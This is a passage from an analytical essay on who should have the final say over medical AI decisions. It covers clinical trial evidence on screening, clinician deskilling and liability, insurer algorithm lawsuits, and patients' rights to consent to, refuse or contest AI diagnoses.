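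Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so a better test of whether patients benefit is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's preset standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups.

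*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That conclusion is reasonable but unproven because, as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

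MASAI is good evidence for adding AI to a screening programme. It doesn't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because the AI didn't decide alone in any group. It counts a little against the idea that more human review is always safer, since most examinations had one reader instead of two and results were no worse. The trial's design may explain part of its success, because a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it again, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped in screening but not in Goh and colleagues' written cases, though nobody has tested it directly.

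Transpara has also changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. If radiologists read the mammograms of the remaining 55% less carefully because the AI rates them low-risk, the newer version won't help those women.

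Other programmes keep the radiologist's judgement separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists first read each examination without seeing the AI's results, so the AI couldn't influence their readings. An examination that the AI rated as risky went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it.

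### Losing the ability to disagree

A reviewer who corrects many errors today may correct fewer after years of working with the software. If the skill she uses to check it fades, *c* falls while her formal authority stays the same, and she is less able to take over when the software breaks down.

The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when AI marked possible adenomas on the screen, and in 40.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is off, at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*.

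The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying, but it is a weak basis for a general claim. The study did not assign the periods at random, so a change in the kind of patient or the season could explain some of the fall. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully without the AI's marks, in which case practice sessions would do little good and reminders might do more. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, by contrast, treats a study by Okumura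 and colleagues as a reassuring sign about long-term use of the same kind of AI.

### What written cases leave out

In an experiment with written cases, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined her, ordered tests and decided which facts to write down. The AI in the "AI alone" condition therefore starts after a person has done much of the work. On the ward, the doctor would have to notice that the patient is confused, or that her skin is mottled, before any software could take it into account. The clues to a missing fact are often ones that only someone in the room can follow up, such as a medicine bottle in a handbag or a relative who looks surprised at an answer.

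BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform doctors using AI on complex reasoning tasks, but says the studies showing this reflect neither the breadth nor the depth of clinical practice. It compares them to licensing exams, which isolate one ability. Many of the doctors had also never used advanced generative AI. Researchers have started to use more realistic tests. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested AI that makes suggestions by voice while the doctor is still questioning the patient. It also cites a later trial of GPT-4, in which doctors received information in stages and did modestly better with AI. But it found signs of over-reliance too, so wrong advice remains a problem even in more realistic tests.

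Written cases also come with an answer key, which leaves out what the patient wants. The old man mentioned earlier had told the nurse that he wanted only to be kept comfortable. An answer key for sepsis would list antibiotics as correct, so a doctor who respected his wish would lose a point. Every such decision counts towards *s*, as if the doctor had spoiled a correct output.

This can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. The doctor overruled 6 of the 90 recommendations that the key counted as right. Suppose that 3 of those 6 patients had refused the treatment. Judged by the patients' own aims, the software was then right in only 87 cases, and the doctor was right in 91, the 88 that the key counted plus these 3. Her final say therefore added four right decisions, instead of losing two as it did by the key.

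This point applies only to a doctor who knows what the patients want, which excludes the hurried night doctor who never read the nurse's note. Software that read the notes could also get those three cases right. Where nearly everyone has the same aim, such as finding breast cancer early, the answer key leaves out much less.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did so, across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Almost any attentive doctor improves on such alerts, since by the break-even rule *c* has to exceed only about 0.14*s*. But the model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Requiring a doctor to approve each alert doesn't help those patients, because there is no alert to approve. The doctors also couldn't see how bad the model was, because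 they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

### Accuracy and outcomes for patients

Most of these results measure how accurately people performed a task. Very few measure what happened to patients.

| Evidence | System tested | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly AI from before the generative systems | Performance on many kinds of task |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Generative AI | Performance, including speed and creative quality |
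| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, late 2023 | Reasoning on written cases |
| Wrong-advice trial in Pakistan | ChatGPT-4o, mid-2025 | Reasoning on written cases |
| Trial of warnings | ChatGPT-5.1 | Reasoning on written cases |
| Polish colonoscopy study | AI introduced in late 2021 | Adenomas found without AI |
| MASAI | Transpara 1.7, 2021–2022 | Cancers found, and cancers that appeared after a clear result |

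Only MASAI's count of interval cancers comes close to measuring how patients fared. Finding an adenoma matters because removing it can prevent cancer, but the colonoscopy studies didn't follow patients long enough to count cancers. In a randomised trial at four stroke centres, AI that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes, but the researchers designed the trial to measure time, not how well patients recovered.

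Emanuel and his co-authors cite one trial that followed real patients with less human involvement. In 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who had a voice-based AI adjust their insulin doses reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from a physician. This is a reason not to make such patients wait for a doctor to approve every change. But the task was narrow and had a numerical target, and reaching the right dose sooner doesn't necessarily mean avoiding the complications of diabetes.

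None of these trials compared the health of patients assigned to software that acted alone with that of patients assigned to the same software and a doctor who could overrule it. Without such a trial, nobody knows how many more or fewer patients die in any part of medicine when a human has the final say.

### Reviewing fewer cases

A hospital can have a doctor review only the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose the sepsis software flags 20 of its 100 recommendations as uncertain, and those 20 include 8 of its 10 errors. With 12 of the flagged recommendations right and 8 wrong, *c* has to exceed only 1.5*s* for review to improve accuracy. The same doctor, correcting 40% of errors and reversing 1 in 15 correct recommendations, would correct about three errors and introduce about one. Roughly 92 of the 100 decisions would be right, compared with 88 when she reviewed them all, and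 she would have five times as long for each review.

Nobody looks at the other two errors, however, and the scheme fails if the software is most confident when it is wrong. Still, some evidence supports giving people and AI separate parts of the work. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with a division of labour performed better than those without one, when each was compared with the better of the human or AI alone. They caution that this is only a correlation, and in 2024 they had found just three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. MASAI, in which a second radiologist read only the examinations with the highest risk score, shows that such a division can work in an ordinary screening programme.

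## The clinician as final arbiter

A hospital that sends only its doubtful cases to a human must still choose that human, almost always a clinician. Most writers on the subject also choose the clinician. The 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 13 papers in which the clinician remains responsible for diagnosis and treatment, even where AI improves performance. Two papers describe how vendors, developers and the designers of hospital workflows increasingly influence those decisions too, while the clinician remains responsible.

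### The case for the clinician

The doctor on the sepsis ward doesn't need to understand machine learning, because medical school and years of supervised work have taught her to see when a diagnosis doesn't fit her patient. New British doctors, for example, must complete a series of recorded sessions in which a supervisor watches them carry out procedures and gives feedback, according to *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), a paper on oversight in the National Health Service (NHS).

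The clinician is at the bedside and can ask a second question if the first answer sounds odd, which gives her facts that the software lacks. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) notes that patients describe illness in their own ways, and that some of what they say doesn't fit any category the software can process. It also counts an experienced clinician's trained gut feeling as valuable knowledge, although hard to quantify.

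The doctor also has a duty to put the patient she is treating first, whereas a developer has to satisfy many hospitals and a hospital has to consider its budget and all its other patients. If she fails in that duty, she can lose her licence, and software faces no comparable penalty. Courts in England and Wales also judge her under the Bolam test, by whether a reasonable body of other doctors would have considered her conduct acceptable.

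Patients seem to want clinicians in this role. Baydili and colleagues cite an international survey by the World Endoscopy Organization in which 92.3% of patients thought that an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. The endoscopists worried about liability, extra work and dependence on AI. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, write that physicians are, and feel, responsible for what happens to patients, and shield them from harmful AI outputs. Price (2024) pointed out that doctors also benefit from being the "captain" of the health care ship, because it protects their jobs and prestige.

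### Blame without control

David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that this arrangement in effect moves final responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to clinicians. Clinicians already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention. Reviewing AI gives them a second job of overseeing software whose workings they can't see and interpreting its output in light of each patient's medical, cultural and moral circumstances. The arrangement works only if they can do both jobs and still catch errors reliably.

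The clinician's burden is heaviest where nobody else has checked the system. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but many hospitals develop their own unregulated risk scores for emergency departments. They add that much of the generative AI in primary care is general-purpose and also unregulated. A family doctor who consults a chatbot may therefore be the only check on its output, whereas a radiologist approves the output of a system that regulators also oversee.

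Rejecting an output can also burden a doctor more than accepting it. If AI flags a thyroid nodule that she considers harmless, for instance, she has to document and justify her decision not to order a biopsy. According to HealthExec's summary of a JAMA analysis by Price and colleagues, a doctor whose patient comes to harm faces a higher risk of a malpractice suit if she rejected AI advice that matched established guidelines or followed AI advice to depart from them. Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before holding doctors liable for rejecting it. Until courts accept that defence, the safest course for the doctor is to give the usual treatment whatever the software recommends, which would make the software useless in the cases where its recommendation is better.

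When something goes wrong, the doctor can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, even if nobody planned it that way. Many people share control over the sepsis software, but most did their part months ago. A developer chose the training data, a manager bought the product and an administrator set the alarm threshold. Only the doctor was on the ward when the patient was harmed. Investigators who ask who could have prevented the harm will find her first, and her power to override the software will look like proof that she was in control.

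In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) call the clinician a "liability sink" because she takes on liability that would otherwise fall on people whose earlier decisions she couldn't influence. Their project compared six ways of using AI in a consultation. Some versions only drew attention to information, some recommended a treatment, and some dealt with the patient directly and left the clinician to approve or veto the decision later. British clinicians used a simulated AI tool in mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. Each clinician tried three randomly chosen versions. Clinicians and actors worried about what would happen if the clinician and the tool disagreed, and all thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

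They were predicting what the law would do, and no court has tested the prediction on these cases. But even if they were wrong, a doctor who expects to take the blame for a tool may switch it off. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper from the same project, adds that reducing a doctor to a "sense check" on the AI leaves her less able to respond to what the patient wants, which is what she does best.

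A defender of the clinician can accept most of this, because a doctor can have the final say about a patient's treatment without being the guarantor of the software. Baydili and colleagues divide the responsibility three ways. Developers are responsible for defining what the system is for, documenting its limits and validating updates. Hospitals are responsible for buying it, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring it, and clinicians for interpreting its output for the patient in front of them. If the software ignored nurses' notes and nobody had told the doctor, the hospital should take the blame. If the screen showed a drug allergy in red and the doctor prescribed the drug anyway, she should take the blame, and calling her a crumple zone would not excuse her.

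Developers have not simply imposed this role on doctors. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, has its own framework in which a clinician supervises AI outputs and signs them off. But even when responsibility is divided sensibly on paper, an injured patient can still sue the clinician, the only person she met.

### What Price leaves to the bedside

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that the idea of the physician as finally responsible no longer describes modern medical technology and practice very well. Someone has to make sure that a system works in general, in the hospital using it, and for the patient at the time. Price divides these tasks among three levels of governance.

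| Level | Who acts | Task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The FDA, national accreditation laboratories, medical organisations | Set standards and test whether the system is safe and effective | Limited scrutiny before approval and very little afterwards |
| Local | The hospital or health system | Test the system with its own patients, equipment and staff | Smaller hospitals lack the experts and money |
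| Bedside | The clinician | Catch errors, adjust for this patient's circumstances, notice bias | Too little time and training, and automation bias |

In practice, clinicians have to deal with whatever the first two levels miss. The Regulatory Review reports one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital would see some of the wrong answers, but she couldn't discover their cause from her own patients.

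Performance also changes over time. Price (2026) recounts in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that systems that predicted sepsis became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, because hospitals had very different patients. Doctors also cannot always look up whether a system suits a particular patient. Price cites a study of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, which found that developers had reported results by sex for fewer than a third of the devices and by age for fewer than a quarter.

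While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give them a clear and limited job, train them for it, and keep monitoring how the human and the AI perform together. In the long run, he wants the FDA to have developers test systems with minimal clinical oversight, so that places without specialists can use them. Experts would then audit random samples to see whether the systems still worked. Price told Michigan Law, his own law school, that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check each answer. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute, the researcher Bergman makes a similar point about staffing. He says AI that helps clinicians work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the supply of clinicians still limits how many patients they can treat.

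Price is right that a doctor can't do the work of the FDA or a hospital's testing department. That is a reason not to use her as quality control for the software, but his own scheme still leaves her to judge whether an output suits the patient at hand. His long-term plan also depends on the levels of governance he considers weakest, since he calls the existing mechanisms for catching safety problems "deeply inadequate". Removing the clinician before those mechanisms improve would take away a check that sometimes works without replacing it. The case for removing the clinician is much stronger for eye screening in a town with no ophthalmologist, where requiring one means that nobody gets screened, than for a sepsis ward with a doctor nearby.

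### When the clinician and the software disagree

A clinician who has the final say still has to decide how to use it. Pozzi and colleagues discuss three kinds of advice (defer to the AI, overrule it, or get a second opinion) and apply them to an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Clots in the lung can kill, and the standard treatment is a blood thinner. But a clot this small may not need treating, and this patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. The AI, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, who is experienced, would give none and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with them.

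Writers such as Grote and Berens (2020), whose argument Pozzi and colleagues describe, make the case for deferring to the algorithm. Grote and Berens imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree, with about equal confidence, about whether a patient has skin cancer. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, so she can't easily tell how much weight to give it. They thought deferring would seem reasonable, because the algorithm had probably learned from several experts and she is only one.

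An example shows when this is good advice. Suppose the dermatologist and the algorithm each judge whether 100 marks on the skin are cancerous. She is right about 80 and it is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will be right about 8 of the 10 marks the algorithm gets wrong, and it will be right about 18 of the 20 she gets wrong. They therefore disagree about 26 marks, and she is right about only 8 of them. If she knows nothing else about the case, she should defer to the algorithm.

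In another 100 cases, the algorithm lacks an important fact that the clinician has, so its accuracy falls to 60% while hers stays at 80%. She alone is right in 32 of these cases and the algorithm alone in 12. She is now right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements, so deferring would be a mistake. To decide whether to defer, she needs to know whether the algorithm lacks such a fact.

Pozzi and colleagues reject a general rule that doctors should defer to AI, partly because Dr Parker and the program rely on different evidence. The program has compared this patient with many similar ones, while she has seen how stable the patient is and heard about the earlier bad experience. They also think researchers often exaggerate how far AI outperforms doctors, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment.

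Pozzi and colleagues complain that European law, the WHO and the American Medical Association all want humans to be able to override AI, but say little about when they should. Overriding a machine can do harm. In 2015, five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues had to use an example from outside medicine because researchers have hardly studied patients harmed when a doctor rejected correct AI advice.

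Kempt and Nagel (2022) proposed that whenever a physician and a program disagree about a diagnosis, another physician should automatically give a second opinion. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a program can't. In Dr Parker's case, however, treatment only works if it starts promptly, and the second doctor might suggest yet another treatment. The rule also doesn't catch mistakes that the doctor and the program share. In the first skin cancer example, the dermatologist and the algorithm are both wrong about 2 of the 100 marks, and nobody would ask for a second opinion on those. If she looks at the algorithm's answer before forming her own, their mistakes are no longer independent, and they will probably both be wrong about more marks.

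Pozzi and colleagues think Dr Parker should find out why her judgment differs from the program's recommendation. If the program used only the scan, her observations are extra evidence and give her a good reason not to follow the recommendation. If the recommendation already takes the earlier bleeding into account but gives it a different weight than she does, she has more reason to doubt herself, and could reconsider, repeat a test or ask a colleague if there is time. The program's recommendation may also be meant to prevent harm from the clot, while hers is meant to prevent bleeding. No test can settle which danger matters more to this patient. In any case, since her assessment and the program's output both indicate a clot, she has to tell the patient about it and keep watching for changes.

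She could also choose a short course of blood thinners, a compromise between the two plans. According to Pozzi and colleagues, she would not have overruled the program. But her decision would have replaced its output, so she would have overridden it, even though she took it seriously first. The compromise also isn't safer just because it is in the middle. If the program recommended the full dose only because it didn't know about the bleeding, a short course would expose the patient to some of the same danger for no good reason.

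Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have a standard protocol for all disagreements. That seems right, but a hospital can still tell its doctors in advance what data each system reads. It can do this without knowing how the system reaches its conclusions, and it would help Dr Parker distinguish a missing fact from a difference in judgement. The information has to be complete and correct. Price describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato in which physicians who received a little accurate information about a model's recommendations did worse than the model alone. Those who received a lot of accurate information did better than the model, and those who received a lot of partly accurate information did worse.

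### Several clinicians, one decision

Dr Parker decides alone, but much of hospital medicine is teamwork. Morgan and colleagues examined clinical oversight in the NHS using the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied the rules people follow in institutions, whether written or not. They drew mainly on published literature and didn't observe wards, so they offer a sketch for others to test. In their account, every admitted patient has a named consultant who is responsible for their care. But the treatment plan may come from a meeting of several professions and a conversation with the patient, and each professional may be liable for their part.

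Suppose the sepsis software recommends an antibiotic at night. A nurse has noted that the patient looks no worse than yesterday, a junior doctor accepts the recommendation, a pharmacist checks the dose, and the responsible consultant is asleep at home. A rule that "a clinician must approve the recommendation" could refer to any of them. The consultant, who has the most authority, knows the least about what has happened that night. Several people could catch a mistake, but only if they don't each assume that someone else has checked.

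Software can also weaken the way teams check each other. Senior doctors often question juniors closely about the reasoning behind a recommendation. A junior who can only reply that the software suggested it gives the senior very little to question. Rank already discourages juniors from challenging their seniors, and a senior who agrees with the software may be even harder to contradict. Morgan and colleagues also worry that if software takes over the tasks on which juniors learn, they may be less able to oversee it when they become consultants. Data specialists could help the team question the software, but a 2022 report by two NHS bodies found few of them in senior positions, and the NHS classed their pay as administrative or clerical.

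### The insurer's doctor

A doctor who works for a health insurer is a clinician too. The American insurer Cigna used an algorithm called PxDx when reviewing claims for payment. According to documents obtained by the news organisation ProPublica, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*; NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). That comes to about 100 hours in total.

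Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". It said the lawsuits that followed were based on a fundamental misunderstanding of how the review process works and when the company uses it.

If the reported figures are right, these reviews met a requirement that a doctor decide, but hardly any of the reasons for wanting a doctor applied. The reviewers had medical training and licences, but they weren't with the patients, and in 1.2 seconds they couldn't have learned anything about them that wasn't already in the algorithm's data. They also worked for the company that would otherwise have had to pay. A doctor can judge a case from a distance, just as a radiologist in another city can read a scan, but she has to look at the evidence. California's SB 1120 now addresses part of the problem by requiring an insurer's reviewer to consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

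An employer can also let clinical staff make decisions but punish them for using their own judgement. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports on a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. Internal documents showed that the target in 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. Staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor had said. UnitedHealth is defending that suit, and Humana faces a similar one over the same tool.

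The Cigna case began in a federal court in California in 2023. The plaintiffs say that the company's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors weren't involved in reviewing patients' claims. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let at least some of the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. Only two of the six named plaintiffs were left by August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent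 a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

Even a victory for the patients might not establish how closely a doctor has to look at a case. Drozd let those claims proceed because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. An insurer with less demanding terms could argue that it had a weaker duty to its customers.

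## The patient as final arbiter: consent, refusal and contest

The simplest reason for giving the patient the final say is that the treatment is done to her body, whichever clinician approves it. As long as she is able to give or refuse permission, nobody may operate on her or give her drugs without it. A further reason is that treatment serves her aims, such as living longer or walking without pain.

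These reasons give the patient different amounts of authority. Because the body is hers, she has a veto. If the software and the surgeon both recommend an operation and she refuses, it doesn't happen, even if her reason is poor. Because the aims are hers, she also has a claim to choose among the treatments on offer. But neither reason makes her the judge of medical facts. Her decision doesn't affect whether a lump is benign, though she may know something that helps someone else find out. She also can't demand any treatment she likes. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that medical professionals decide how to process samples, which tests to run and which treatments to offer, partly because they oversee how the NHS spends its money. The patient can therefore be the final arbiter of whether a treatment goes ahead while other people, or software, decide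 which treatments she can choose from.

### Computer paternalism

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in somebody's best interests against her expressed preference. Medicine has moved away from it over the past 20 years. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall warned that with AI "we risk a shift back to more paternalistic medicine in a different guise" (quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*). She argues that software which ranks treatments by a fixed goal has already made a value judgement that belongs to the patient, and she calls this "computer paternalism". IBM's Watson for Oncology, for instance, ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by how good that life would be.

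Suppose two women have the same advanced cancer. With chemotherapy, each can expect to live 14 months, eight of them with constant nausea and exhaustion. With comfort care alone, each can expect to live nine months at home, feeling fairly well. Software that ranks treatments by length of life would put chemotherapy first for both.

Let *q* be the value a patient places on a month of those side effects, as a fraction of a good month. Chemotherapy then gives her the equivalent of 6 + 8*q* good months and comfort care gives her nine, so chemotherapy is better for her only if *q* is more than 3/8. The first woman dreads being ill and puts *q* at 0.2, so chemotherapy is worth 7.6 good months to her and she should refuse it. The second puts *q* at 0.7, so it is worth 11.6 to her and she should accept. Ranking treatments by length of life sets *q* at 1 for everybody, so the developers have chosen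 a value even if they never discussed it. *Owning Decisions* observes that a system can get all the facts right and still evaluate them differently from the person using it.

A more sophisticated formula wouldn't solve this. The second woman may most want to meet a granddaughter who is due in a year, in which case extra months matter to her mainly if she lives to see the birth. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses a similar patient, Alice. Even software built to maximise length of life might recommend palliative care for her, if it estimated that chemotherapy wouldn't gain her enough time to see the birth. Bob, who has to judge the recommendation, at least learns what to ask next if he knows what the software maximises, namely how likely Alice is to be alive in a year with each treatment. The paper therefore goes too far in inferring that this knowledge gives him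 no help in deciding whether to defer to the software. Software that reported such estimates and left the ranking to Alice would avoid most of McDougall's objection.

Some patients would want help ranking their aims. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* describes a trial version of GPT-4 that imitates different models of how doctors talk to patients. Software could in principle help a patient work out her aims instead of assuming them, though she would need to watch for aims the software had suggested.

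A ranking of treatments becomes paternalism through the clinician, who might act on it without asking the patient or mention only the top treatment. Gerdes (2025) describes a possible "double paternalism", in which the physician follows a tool she can't understand and the patient follows the physician. Whether McDougall's fear comes true therefore depends a good deal on the clinician, and on what the patient can do if the clinician simply passes the recommendation on.

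### Four powers

A patient can have four different powers over a decision that involves AI, and people often run them together under the name of autonomy.

| Power | What the patient controls | What she doesn't control | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting to treatment | Whether anyone gives her the treatment | Which system proposed it, and which options it left out | The options, with their benefits and risks |
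| Refusing the use of AI | Whether software contributes to her care, where staff can avoid it | What the doctors decide without it, and software built into the hospital's routine | Whether staff use AI, what it does, where her data go and how far a person checks it |
| Contesting a diagnosis | Whether the hospital has to explain it | Whether the hospital changes it | How the system used data, its possible biases, its performance, and who did what |
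| Getting a second opinion | Whether an independent source assesses her case | Which opinion is right, and what the first system does to the next patient | The same as for contesting, and how independent the second source is |

Consent has the strongest legal basis of the four, but it gives the patient the least influence over the software. A woman who agrees to chemotherapy hasn't approved the software's ranking that put it first, and may not know there was a ranking. It is unclear whether doctors must disclose every use of AI. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions, though Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* mentions a proposed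 EU charter of digital patients' rights that would add this right and a right to meaningful human contact.

*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (Khan and Ewuoso, 2024) argues that opaque software undermines consent because a clinician can't share what she doesn't know. It gives the example of software that recommends a blood transfusion for anaemia without showing which of the patient's values it took into account, an omission that would matter to a Jehovah's Witness. But the same argument would rule out consent to lithium, which patients validly give although nobody fully understands how the drug works. A Jehovah's Witness needs to know that the treatment involves blood and that there are alternatives, and her doctor can tell her both without understanding how the software works. Consent fails when the software has left out an alternative and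 neither doctor nor patient notices.

### Refusing the software

A patient who distrusts an AI system can refuse the treatment it recommends, because the law accepts any reason for refusal. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that it is less clear whether she could stop a laboratory from analysing her tissue samples with AI. Members of the focus groups in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute or correct its recommendations.

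Thomas Ploug, a philosopher, and Søren Holm, a doctor and philosopher, have done much of the work on what rights patients should have over the use of AI in their care. One is a right to insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, even if they use some AI equipment to do so. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, think the best justification for this right is political, because it lets people act on their concerns about the place of AI in society, provided those concerns are rational and rest on reasons other citizens could accept.

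The proviso is awkward because applying it would require a hospital to examine a patient's politics before honouring her refusal, although it doesn't ask someone who refuses blood to defend her theology. A patient's interests in privacy and in knowing who takes part in her care are a firmer basis for refusal. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) rely on interests of this kind in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*. They compare a language model to a trainee who assists at an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing about the trainee, even though the trainee's part isn't a separate treatment.

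A patient who says "don't use AI on me" may not have a particular use in mind. The hospital might use a language model to write notes, look up research, estimate her risk and suggest treatments. Temsah and colleagues say the doctor should ask what worries her, tell her what the model does and whether her data leave the hospital, and then work out which uses staff can avoid. They think she has a strong claim to keep AI out of her care, especially where it threatens her privacy, but a weaker claim to a completely AI-free service, because maintaining one would take staff, time and money.

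That is reasonable, but the right then depends on the hospital's ability to work without AI. A hospital that no longer has enough radiologists to read scans unaided can accept a patient's refusal but have no alternative to offer. Temsah and colleagues expect clinicians to lose skills as they rely on these models, which would make refusing riskier. Refusal can still be sensible for a patient from a group on which developers have hardly tested the system.

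### Contesting a diagnosis

A patient who wants the benefits of the software but doubts its answer needs a way to dispute that answer. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) call a right merely to say "I disagree" empty. They argue that an effective right entitles the patient to an adequate explanation, and they list, under four headings, the 13 pieces of information it requires.

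A woman with dark skin has a dark streak under a toenail. The clinic's software classifies it as a bruise, but she fears it is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She can ask what types of personal data the software used and where they came from. Her record turns out to mention an injury to that toe, but the injury was another patient's.

The patient can ask what data the developers trained the system on, who labelled it and how the system was tested for bias. If nearly all the training pictures showed pale skin, she has a reason to doubt the result.

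The patient can ask how accurate the system is, how testers established this, which inputs mattered most, which other diagnoses were possible and how likely each was, and what would lead the clinic to reconsider. Less likely diagnoses can matter because a 12% chance of melanoma would be a good reason for a biopsy even though a bruise is more likely.

Finally, she can ask what the software did, what the staff did and who is legally responsible. She may learn that the dermatologist approved the result without looking at her toe.

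Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, a clinic must always tell the patient that it used AI advice. It must also be able to provide the rest of this information, but only has to do so if she contests the diagnosis. Nobody needs to follow every step of the model's calculation, so clinics can keep using the most accurate systems.

Some of her questions are still hard to answer. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) write that current methods mostly show which features of the input mattered to a classification. They don't explain why the answer was a bruise and not melanoma. A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the system most, would probably highlight the dark streak, which she had already noticed. The doctor then simplifies an explanation that the method has already simplified. But her best grounds for complaint were the false injury, the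 pale training pictures and the missing examination, and a clinic can find those in ordinary records.

A patient who contests the diagnosis gets an explanation and, if the staff think she has a point, another look at the toe, but she doesn't get the final say. The clinic's own employees help her judge whether her complaint is justified, and if they remain unconvinced, she has to go elsewhere.

### A second opinion

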